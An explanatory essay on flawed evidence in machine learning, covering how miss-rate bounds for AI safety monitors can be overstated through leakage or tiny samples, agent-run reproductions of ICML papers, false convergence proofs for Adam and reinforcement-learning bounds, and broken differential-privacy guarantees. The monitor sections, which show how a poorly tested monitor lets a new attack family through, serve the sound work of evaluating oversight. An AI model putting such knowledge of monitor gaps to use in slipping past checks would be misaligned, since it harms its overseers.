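statcheck would find little to read in machine learning papers, which put most of their results in tables. *statcheck is flawed by design* (2024) criticizes the program for skipping tables and almost any result in an unusual format. Somebody could write a similar program for monitors, which would recompute the bound from the number of cases, the number of misses and the confidence level. But it would have the problem that Schmidt describes. Engineers who allow for the similarity between their test prompts might report a bound of 3.3% from 300 cases, and the program would flag them. Engineers who ignore the similarity would report 1% and pass.

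### Data leakage

Recomputing a number also can't show that the test was too easy. *Data leakage* occurs when a model is trained on information it won't have in real use, typically information about the test cases. Suppose engineers write attack prompts in families of 25 variants, then randomly assign 80% of the prompts to training the monitor and 20% to testing it. Almost every test prompt will have close variants in the training data. If the monitor catches every prompt from families it has seen but only 90% of prompts from new families, it will miss practically nothing in the test, while an attacker who uses a new family will get through one time in ten. The engineers could avoid this by putting each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

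*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reviews of leakage from fields that use machine learning as a tool. The share of affected papers ranged from 11 of 58 in software engineering to all 62 in radiology, with 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry. Across nine of the reviews, 244 of 416 papers (59%) were affected.

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had identified problems, so that percentage is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole. Some of the counts may also include faults other than leakage, and most of the papers come from applied fields rather than the conferences where researchers publish new guarantees. Still, leakage is common enough that a reader who sees a low miss rate should ask how the researchers separated training data from test data.

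### Fifty trials without a failure

Even with a clean test, the interval around the result can be too narrow. Suppose a company runs 50 dangerous cases and its monitor catches all of them. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

With an observed miss rate of zero, this gives 0 ± 0, the zero-width interval that Langford warned about. The exact calculation gives a very different answer:

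95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when the sample contains few or no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the theorem are usually far too narrow when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred items.

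The problem remains with one miss in a sample of 50. The usual 95% interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, while the exact one extends to 10.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the usual method appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of items. Even that may be too few for a good safety monitor, because the method's reliability depends on the number of failures in the sample. If a monitor misses one dangerous case in 2,000 on average, a test with 2,000 dangerous cases has a 37% chance of containing no misses, in which case the usual method again gives an interval of zero width. Better methods take little effort to use, and Bowyer and colleagues provide a small Python library for Bayesian ones.

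Many evaluations don't report any uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, only 16% of these articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also reports that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using whatever cases are easy to get), which can bias results in ways that even an exact confidence interval cannot correct.

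A comparison without a statistical test can easily mislead. Suppose one monitor misses none of 50 cases and another misses two of a different 50. The first would rank higher in a results table, but if two misses were distributed at random among the 100 cases, both would fall on the same monitor about half the time. The data barely support the ranking, though it could still be right, as *EvalSafetyGap* notes about such comparisons in general.

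### Rerunning papers with AI agents

None of these checks verifies the raw results. In July 2026, two projects began using AI agents to rerun experiments from papers at ICML, another major machine learning conference.

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers that ICML had selected for oral presentation, or 0.7% of submissions. According to a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in each of eight. A second account, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), gives the same two counts, but out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above 80% is therefore 7.6% or 8.7%, depending on which total is used.

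SAI reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper, but 42–50% after it excluded experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Many of the remaining failures came from missing files, incomplete instructions and software that no longer installs, so the results don't show that nine in ten of these papers are wrong. Four papers depended on AI models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those results. Cost is another obstacle, as SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and over $100,000 for 17 of the papers.

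Two of SAI's examples show the difference between "could not be rerun" and "wrong". One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%, which contradicts the claim. Another paper reported a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its public code contained neither the judge nor a script that could produce the table. Those scores may be accurate, but an outsider can't check them.

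The second project was an open challenge. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the organizers, who run a platform for sharing AI models, invited people to point coding agents at ICML papers and publish logbooks of the results. An automated judge then checked the logbooks. A published summary of the outcome, as reported by Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives these figures for the 2,226 papers that participants examined:

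| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

The categories overlap, but at least a quarter of the papers must have ended with no claim verified or disputed. Hugging Face told the agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper came without code or data, so many agents had to build a simplified version. In one logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant tested whether a model solved more of ten problems when it got several attempts. This test was a stand-in for what most language model papers claim, and no result could have refuted a particular paper.

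The 23% is not a rate of confirmed errors either. One participant's *Falsification logbook* marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's tables. For example, the paper reports a 45% drop in performance, but the participant calculates a drop of 26 percentage points, or 35%. Like a flag from statcheck, such a discrepancy may reveal a real error in the text even though the experiment is sound.

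Some of the reported errors were real, though. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that short experiments had missed, and code that optimized a different quantity from the one in the paper. Authors confirmed several of the problems and began corrections, but further review disproved some of the alleged falsifications.

Such rates depend heavily on how much material the authors provide. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams checked 64 recent psychology articles. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, because they then had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and which cases the authors had left out.

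The best-checked evidence on machine learning code comes from *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 experimental papers from the conference and had an AI agent compare each paper with its code. The agent could retrieve code for only 87 papers, in which it reported 609 discrepancies, 388 of them of medium or high severity. Eleven machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

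Most of the discrepancies were either missing code, which leaves a measured result unverified, or mismatches between a paper's description and its code.

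## False theorems about two learning algorithms, Adam and posterior sampling

An experiment can succeed even when a theorem in the same paper is false, so rerunning the code won't necessarily expose a bad proof. The best-known example is Adam, a method for training neural networks that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. Their paper has nearly 250,000 citations, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026). Kingma and Ba's paper included a proof that Adam converges, and nobody published a counterexample until 2018.

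The theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, has a longer series of such errors. For example, a 2017 bound by Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia for a method called posterior sampling depended on a false lemma.

### Regret

The theorems in both cases limit a quantity called *regret*. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks a point x_t and then learns its loss, f_t(x_t). When someone trains a neural network, x stands for the network's parameters, and each round uses a new batch of data. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single point, chosen with hindsight:

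R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x)

The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret R_T/T shrinks to zero. If regret is 10√T, for example, the average is 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's average regret goes to zero in this way.

### Why Adam goes to the wrong end

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the slope g_t at the current point and one of its square:

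m_t = β1 m_(t−1) + (1 − β1) g_t

v_t = β2 v_(t−1) + (1 − β2) g_t²

x_(t+1) = x_t − α_t m_t / √v_t

The settings β1 and β2 determine how slowly Adam forgets old slopes, and people typically use 0.9 and 0.999. In the theory, the step size α_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Dividing by √v_t makes the steps smaller where recent slopes have been steep.

In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first appeared in 2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar constructed a problem with one variable, x, between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step and −x on the other two, where C is greater than 2. The total loss over three steps is (C − 2)x, and since C − 2 is positive, the best constant choice is x = −1.

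They set β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 if C = 3. After a few rounds v_t settles into a repeating cycle, and the movements of x, in units of the step size, are as follows:

| Slope | √v_t | Ordinary gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad (the repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2.86 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

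Gradient descent, which follows the raw slopes, moves toward −1. Adam divides the large slope by a large √v_t, which almost cancels its size, and by the next step that slope has little effect. The two small steps in the wrong direction together move x farther than the one step in the right direction, so x drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval. From then on, the total loss over every three steps is 1 instead of −1, and the average regret stays near 2/3 however long Adam runs.

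The theorem is false even under the assumption in Kingma and Ba's proof that β1 decreases over time. The counterexample with a β1 of zero satisfies any such schedule, and Reddi and colleagues note that their other examples extend to a decreasing β1. They also cover the small constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

One remaining difference is that Reddi and colleagues move x back to the nearest end of the interval whenever a step would take it outside, which the original Adam doesn't do. They therefore arguably refuted a slightly different algorithm. Heilman and Mohanty cite several later examples in which Adam fails without this correction, though under somewhat different conditions.

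### The quantity with the wrong sign

Kingma and Ba adapted a standard argument. With β1 = 0, write r_t = √v_t / α_t for the reciprocal of Adam's effective step size and d_t for the distance between x_t and the best point. Twice the regret in round t is then at most r_t(d_t² − d_(t+1)²) plus a term that the proof handles separately. Adding up the rounds and regrouping gives at most

r_1 d_1² + (r_2 − r_1) d_2² + … + (r_T − r_(T−1)) d_T²

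The interval has length 2, so no squared distance exceeds 4. If none of the brackets is negative, one can replace every d_t² by 4, and the sum simplifies to 4r_T. This grows only like √T, which gives the convergence theorem. But if a bracket is negative, using a larger d_t² makes the sum smaller, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

Reddi and colleagues call the bracket Γ and show that Kingma and Ba wrongly assumed it was nonnegative. Γ is nonnegative in ordinary gradient descent because r_t grows in proportion to √t. In the counterexample, r_t falls from 28.6/α at step 100 to 13.2/α at step 101, where α is the initial step size, so Γ is about −15.5/α.

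### A repair whose proof also had a gap

The repair, AMSGrad, replaces v_t in the denominator with the largest v_t so far. The denominator then never shrinks, so Γ can't be negative. In the example, the denominator stays at 2.86 and x moves toward −1, as the last column of the table shows. Reddi and colleagues proved a regret bound that grows roughly like √T if β1 decreases fast enough.

A year later, Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a problem in that proof too. Reddi and colleagues had treated β1 as equal across steps, although their theorem lets it decrease. The proof recovers the slope g_t from the running average by dividing by 1 − β1, using the current β1. If β1 falls from 0.9 to 0.45 between the first two steps, the factor 1/(1 − β1) drops from 10 to 1.8. The brackets can then be negative again even though the denominator never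 shrinks.

Phuong and Phong say that Kingma and Ba overlooked the same issue. They illustrate it with a counterexample, then give a new convergence proof for AMSGrad and propose a variant, AdamX, that avoids the problem. AMSGrad therefore had a gap in its proof, whereas Adam's theorem was false. Heilman and Mohanty also cite a 2020 analysis that proves a √T bound for AMSGrad when β1 is constant, as it normally is in practice, and less than √β2.

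All these bounds are for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural network losses aren't convex, and *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum.

### When unmodified Adam converges

The counterexample above uses β2 = 0.1, far from the usual 0.999. Reddi and colleagues therefore also proved that for every fixed pair of settings with β1 < √β2, there is a problem on which Adam fails. The settings used to train the language models BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all meet this condition. All four used β1 = 0.9, with β2 = 0.999 for BERT and 0.95 for the others. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used a variant of Adam called AdamW.

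However, the problem on which Adam fails depends on the settings. It has one slope of +c followed by c − 1 slopes of −1, and for BERT's settings c has to be on the order of 1,000. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) emphasizes this dependence and shows that if the problem is fixed first, there are settings for which Adam converges. The earlier result, that for any settings there is a problem on which Adam fails, is also true. Tuning Adam for one task is closer to the case in the 2022 paper, because the task is fixed before the settings are chosen.

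In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty closed most of the remaining gap by proving that Adam fails for *every* fixed β1 and β2, on problems whose slopes never exceed 3. Their example repeats the slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number that depends on the settings. The result also covers AdamW, Muon and several other relatives of Adam. For Adam itself, they also proved a version in which the slopes come in random order.

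By the paper's formulas, this example works only for small δ at the usual settings. Adam drifts the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.00005 with BERT's settings, or about 0.0027 with GPT-3's. The average regret is 2δ/3, which is under 0.002 per step in both cases, on losses that range from about −2 to 2. This failure would be hard to notice in practice, though other problems could be worse.

The literature on Adam's failures also contains errors. A 2026 paper claims that Adam without the interval diverges for all settings. Heilman and Mohanty note that the functions in its example have a jump unless one constant equals 1, and that its proof seems to require β1 < √(1 − β2). BERT and GPT-3 both used a β1 of 0.9, which is above the limits of 0.03 for BERT's β2 and 0.22 for GPT-3's. Heilman and Mohanty think the result is probably right and suggest a different example that should prove it.

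### The posterior sampling bound

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. It then receives a reward and moves at random to a new state, with probabilities it doesn't know. The fastest strategy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and the *diameter* D is the largest of these averages over all pairs of states. Regret over T steps is now T times the best strategy's long-run average reward per step, minus the total reward the agent earned.

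An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. It repeatedly draws one at random, follows the best strategy for it, and updates the distribution with what it observes. Agrawal and Jia claimed in 2017 that a version of this method has regret of order D√(SAT), ignoring logarithms. The best comparable bound, from 2010, was DS√(AT), so their claimed bound was better by a factor of √S.

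Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, traced the improvement to a false lemma. Suppose that the agent has tried an action n times in some state. Let p_i be the true probability of moving to state i, and p̂_i the observed frequency. Give each next state a value v_i between 0 and D. The lemma concerns the largest error that the agent could make in predicting the value of the action:

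Z = max over v of Σ (p̂_i − p_i) v_i

According to the lemma, Z ≤ D√(2 ln(1/ρ)/n) with probability at least 1 − ρ, regardless of the number of states. This is correct for a single list of values chosen before the trials. But Z is a maximum, so the values that attain it can depend on the results of the trials. The same swap of quantifiers occurs when someone tests 100 monitors and quotes the bound for the one with a perfect record.

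Zhang and Ji's counterexample has D = 2 and makes all S next states equally likely. With S = 100 and n = 100 trials, about 37 states never appear. If those states have value 0 and the rest have value 2, the prediction is too high by about 0.73. Under the lemma, this error should be at most 0.49 with 95% probability, but it is almost never that small.

Zhang and Ji themselves let S grow while n stays fixed, so nearly every trial leads to a different state. The average of Z then approaches a value of at least 1, while the lemma implies a limit that falls as n increases. They say the contradiction begins at n = 30, but the limit there is still 1.02. It drops below 1 at n = 32, so the error doesn't affect their argument.

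They also found the faulty step. Agrawal and Jia calculated an average given the value of the maximum, as if that value carried no information about which list of values had produced it. But a list attains the maximum because the sample happened to favor it, so the average that Agrawal and Jia set to zero is negative. A companion lemma, about the random environments that the agent draws, fails in the same way.

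The prediction error can be of order D√(S/n), which is √S times the lemma's bound. Carrying this factor through the argument turns the regret bound from D√(SAT) back into DS√(AT), the bound from 2010. With S = 100, the regret bound is 10 times larger, and guaranteeing a given average regret takes 100 times as many steps, because average regret falls only with the square root of the number of steps. For example, with 10 actions and a diameter of 20, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the claimed bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after 4 billion steps, while the weaker bound guarantees it only after 400 billion.

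Zhang and Ji say only that the original bound "may not" hold, since refuting a lemma doesn't refute the theorem that used it. They also proved that a different algorithm achieves a rate of √(DSAT) when T is large. This rate is better than the one Agrawal and Jia claimed and matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm is hard to run efficiently.

### Other errors in the same line of work

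Agrawal and Jia's bound gives no guarantee if some states are unreachable, because D is then infinite. Unreachable states are common in practice. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the usual list of states includes combinations of position and speed that the car can never have. Algorithms that assume the best about unexplored states may keep trying to reach these impossible ones.

In 2009, Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari proposed a solution called REGAL. It penalizes hypothetical environments in which the starting state makes a large difference to the total reward. This difference is called the *span*. The right penalty depends on how long the next phase of learning will last, which is unknown in advance. A version called REGAL.D therefore starts with an estimate L of the phase's length and doubles it if the phase runs longer.

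Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found a sign error in its proof, nine years after publication. If the actual length is ℓ, which is at most L, the proof has to show that sums of terms like this one are not positive:

c√ℓ − (c/√L) ℓ

Bartlett and Tewari replaced ℓ by L in both parts of the expression, which gives zero. This is valid for the first part, but the second part has a minus sign, so it decreases as ℓ grows. For a guess of 1,024 steps and an actual length of 256, the expression is 16c − 8c = 8c, and it is positive whenever the phase ends early.

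Fruit and colleagues tried to repair the proof by increasing the penalty and by changing the rule for ending a phase, but each change made another part of the bound too large. They suspect the approach can't work when the diameter is infinite. They also found a similar mistake in a 2013 paper by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues.

Two bounds from 2017 for posterior sampling can be infinite, because they are proportional to the largest span of any environment that the agent's initial distribution allows. Fruit and colleagues consider an environment with two states, where the agent earns 1 per step in one and nothing in the other and switches between them with probability θ. The span is 1/(2θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so the bounds are infinite if the initial distribution allows every θ between 0 and 1. The proofs may be correct, but they assume the largest span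 is finite, and common initial distributions don't meet that assumption.

The REGAL paper also contained a lower bound, a claim that no algorithm can do better than the rate D′√(SAT), where D′ is a one-way version of the diameter. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) showed that standard techniques prove only the weaker bound √(D′SAT). They argued that the stronger claim should count as a conjecture and is probably false.

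Osband and Van Roy suspect that the sketched proof double-counts losses. One bad decision can lose the agent about D′ in total reward, because the agent may then spend D′ steps in a state without reward. The proof counts this full loss for every bad decision, but the agent can't make another bad decision during those D′ steps. They conjectured instead that some algorithm achieves √(DSAT), and Zhang and Ji later proved this for long runs, except in very small environments. If the 2009 lower bound and Agrawal and Jia's upper bound had both been right, they would have matched wherever the two diameters are similar, and researchers would have had reason to accept the wrong rate as optimal.

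A more recent error concerns *Bayesian* regret, which is the average regret over environments drawn from the agent's initial distribution. In 2022 Botao Hao and Tor Lattimore claimed a bound of order dH^(3/2)√T for problems in which d numerical features describe the effect of each action and each episode has H steps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which makes such models attractive for large problems.

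Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* that Hao and Lattimore's proof was wrong. Hao and Lattimore compared two environments by multiplying the difference in each next state's probability by that state's value, and then replaced every value with the maximum, H. Suppose an action leads to a good state worth H with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other, and otherwise to a bad state worth 0. The true difference is 0.8H, but replacing both values with H makes it H(0.8 − 0.8) = 0. The argument would imply that all environments of the simplest kind are equally good, so the agent would have nothing to learn.

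This is the same mistake as in the proofs for Adam and REGAL.D. Each proof replaces a quantity with its upper bound without establishing that the quantity's multiplier is nonnegative. A proof assistant would not accept that step without a proof that the multiplier is nonnegative.

Moradipari and colleagues found a second gap in the same proof, where Hao and Lattimore measured what the agent learns as if it already knew the best strategy. The replacement bound for a finite number of states is λ√(HdST) for large T, where λ is at most H + 1. If λ is close to H, this is about √(S/d) times the original claim. That factor is about 3 for 100 states and 10 features, and 100 for a million states and 100 features. However, Moradipari and colleagues' method improved Hao and Lattimore's bound for problems without features by a factor of at least √(SA).

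### What the corrections changed

| Claim | Published | Error reported | Did the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam converges | 2014 | 2018, by Reddi and colleagues | No |
| AMSGrad converges | 2018 | 2019, by Phuong and Phong | Yes, with a new proof |
| D√(SAT) for posterior sampling | 2017 | 2019, by Zhang and Ji | Lost its proof; another algorithm does better |
| REGAL.D's regret bound | 2009 | 2018, by Fruit and colleagues | Lost its proof; repairs failed |
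| REGAL's lower bound | 2009 | 2016, by Osband and Van Roy | Probably false |
| Bayesian bound with d features | 2022 | 2023, by Moradipari and colleagues | Replaced by a bound that depends on S |

Reddi and colleagues were investigating reports that Adam sometimes failed to converge. The researchers who found the reinforcement learning errors were working on the same problems and comparing their own bounds with the published ones. Such scrutiny depends on somebody wanting to improve the result, and it took between one and nine years.

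The corrections had little effect on how people train neural networks. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though Adam has weaker theory. Researchers developed other variants, such as Yogi and AdaBound, partly in response to the counterexample. The counterexample also helps explain why a large β2 is advisable. Adam's users could ignore the theorem because they can see whether the loss falls during training, but a company that relies on a bound for rare failures of a safety monitor has no such check.

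In reinforcement learning, the correction to Agrawal and Jia's bound didn't change what their algorithm does, and Moradipari and colleagues cite experiments in which posterior sampling outperforms its main rivals. The correction matters to anyone who used the original bound to decide how long to train, since with 100 states the estimated training time could be too short by a factor of 100. The loss of REGAL.D had a more direct effect, because REGAL.D was supposed to work without advance knowledge of the span, while the related algorithm REGAL.C needs the user to supply an upper limit on it. Fruit and colleagues offer a replacement, TUCRL, that doesn't need this limit and has a proven bound that grows like √T if the agent starts in a state it can return to.

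## Privacy guarantees that did not hold

A model's accuracy does not show how much it reveals about its training data. To limit that exposure, people who train models rely on *differential privacy*, a mathematical bound on what any attacker can learn about one person. Researchers have claimed this guarantee for algorithms whose proofs were wrong, for code that added too little noise, and for training runs that sampled data differently than the theorem requires.

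### What ε lets an attacker infer

Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as publishing a noisy statistic or training a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighboring datasets differ in one person's record. When δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbor. A positive δ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, often 1 in 100,000.

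By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the output can then multiply the odds that a certain person is in the data by at most e^ε:

| ε | e^ε | A 50% suspicion rises to at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 17% |

An ε of 0.2 therefore leaves the attacker little better off, while an ε of 3 can turn a 50-50 guess into near certainty. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, give ε ≤ 1 as the traditional rule of thumb.

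The usual way to get the guarantee is to add noise. If one person can change a count by at most 1, adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential curve) with scale 1/ε makes the count ε-differentially private. The average error is 5 for an ε of 0.2 and a third for an ε of 3. The largest change one person can cause is the *sensitivity*, and the noise has to grow in proportion to it. The ε values of separate answers also add up, so ten answers with an ε of 0.2 each can have a total ε of 2.

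### Four false proofs of one technique

The *sparse vector technique* appears to get around this adding up. It suits an analyst who has thousands of questions and only wants to know which few of the answers exceed a threshold. For questions with a sensitivity of 1, the correct algorithm works as follows:

1. Add Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to the threshold, once.
2. For each question, add fresh Laplace noise with scale 4c/ε to the true answer.
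3. Report "above" if the noisy answer reaches the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise.
4. Stop after c reports of "above".

The "below" reports add almost no privacy loss. Suppose the threshold noise is 1 higher on the neighboring dataset D′ than on D. No answer differs by more than 1, so each "below" on D is at least as likely on D′. This shift changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), however many questions there are. Relative to the threshold, an answer can now be up to 2 lower on D′ than on D, which reduces the probability of an "above" report by a factor of at most e^(ε/(2c)). There are at most c "above" reports, so together they contribute at most another factor of e^(ε/2), and the total is at most e^ε.

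*Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) compared six versions of the technique. They came from the paper itself, a 2014 textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, Roth's 2011 lecture notes, and papers by Lee and Clifton (2014), Stoddard and colleagues (2014) and Chen and colleagues (2015).

| Version | Departure from the steps above | What it guarantees |
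|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | None | ε |
| Dwork and Roth | Draws new threshold noise after each "above", and more of it | ε |
| Roth's lecture notes | Publishes the noisy answer in place of "above" | Nothing, for any finite ε |
| Lee and Clifton | Noise on the answers doesn't grow with c | ε × (1 + 6c)/4 |
| Stoddard and colleagues | No noise on the answers, and no limit on "above" reports | Nothing, for any finite ε |
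| Chen and colleagues | Noise on the answers doesn't grow, and no limit on "above" reports | Nothing, for any finite ε |

So four of the six broke their stated guarantee, or four of the five that Lyu and colleagues hadn't written themselves.

The version by Stoddard and colleagues is the easiest to refute. For example, a hospital might ask whether at least 100 patients have condition A, and then the same about condition B. In dataset D, the counts are 100 and 101. In D′, one patient has A instead of B, so the counts are 101 and 100. This version adds noise only to the threshold, and we call that noise ρ.

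On D, the output "below, above" appears if ρ is more than 0 and at most 1. With a claimed ε of 0.2, this happens in about 5% of runs. On D′, the same output would require ρ to be more than 1 and at most 0, which is impossible. An attacker who sees "below, above" therefore knows for certain which condition the patient has. (Lyu and colleagues use a threshold of zero, but the argument is the same.)

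The faulty proof bounded the "below" and "above" reports separately and multiplied the bounds as if the reports were independent, but both depend on the same ρ. Taken alone, the "below" report is 1.11 times as likely on D as on D′, and the "above" report is 1.10 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.21, just within the permitted e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

Lyu and colleagues consider the error in the lecture notes minor, because a corrected algorithm gives the same results up to constant factors. They call the results of the three later papers invalid, because those results were meant to improve accuracy at a given level of privacy, and adding enough noise to guarantee that privacy makes accuracy much worse. Lee and Clifton used their version to find between 50 and 400 frequent combinations of items. By Lyu and colleagues' formula for that use, the algorithm guaranteed only an ε about 38 to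 300 times the stated one.

The first paper to report errors in these variants also contained an error. It included a flawed proof that a general form of the last three versions is not differentially private for any finite ε. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the same argument would also show that their own algorithm, which they had proved private, was not. The conclusion still holds for at least the version by Chen and colleagues, for which there is a different proof, so the error was a proof gap.

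Software can now catch these mistakes. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) describes a tool that verified a correct version after a person supplied one key step, and calls the proof "notoriously tricky" to write by hand. The automatic tester in *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) rejected the four wrong variants and accepted the two right ones.

AI models are less dependable judges of privacy guarantees. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if the privacy guarantees claimed for 125 research-level algorithms were true. The most accurate model, OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5.5, was right 88% of the time. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 66%, because 83 of the claims were false. About 19% of the guarantees that GPT-5.5 accepted did not hold.

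### An attack on 200,000 models

A privacy guarantee can fail despite a correct proof if the program adds the wrong amount of noise. In February 2022 Timothy Stevens and colleagues released Backpropagation Clipping, a method for training neural networks privately. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, their code reached 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 1 in 100,000. The claimed result was about 30 times better than the previous state of the art.

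Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the claim in the same month with a *privacy audit*, in which researchers attack the system and work out how large ε must be for the attack to succeed as often as it does. The attacker receives a trained model and guesses whether one particular example was in its training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "yes" guesses among models trained with the example. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of "yes" guesses among models trained without it. If S is the set of models that make the attacker guess "yes", these rates are the two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy, so

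TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The team added one image to MNIST, a mislabeled digit with a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it, then guessed that a model had been trained with the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. They got 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. If ε were 0.21, there would be at most about 216 true positives at that false positive rate.

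Putting the raw counts into the formula gives an ε of 3.3. To allow for chance, Tramèr and colleagues used exact confidence limits, which put the true positive rate above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%:

ε > ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

The probability that chance alone produced a bound this high is less than 1 in 10 billion. The true ε could be much larger than 2.79, because the audit measures only what one fairly simple attack achieved.

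The researchers tried 25 images and many loss thresholds before choosing the best ones. Reporting results from those trials would have repeated the mistake of testing 100 monitors and quoting the bound for the one with the luckiest result, so they discarded the trial models and trained new ones. They also note that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

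The code divided by the batch size twice. Each training step averages the losses of a batch of 4,096 images, which already divides each image's influence by 4,096. The code capped this influence after the division, but then divided the cap by 4,096 again when it calculated the sensitivity, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in earlier code.

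Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began to correct the noise. The audit found no fault in their theory, but the correct noise makes the model considerably less accurate, so it no longer reaches 98.9% accuracy at an ε of 0.21.

### Proved for random draws, run on shuffled data

DP-SGD, the most common private training method, processes a batch of records at each step. It computes how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a maximum size, adds up the changes, and adds noise to the total. The privacy analysis usually assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which every record has the same small, independent chance of entering each batch. The random selection helps privacy because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record.

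Most programs shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, which is simpler and faster than Poisson sampling and suits the hardware better. In the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, Martín Abadi and colleagues acknowledged the difference and wrote that they assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Other researchers then trained on shuffled batches but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

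In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated ε under Poisson sampling and under shuffling for a single pass through the data in 10,000 steps. At a low noise level (0.5 times the maximum change per record), ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.994 with shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection at this noise level. At a noise level of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

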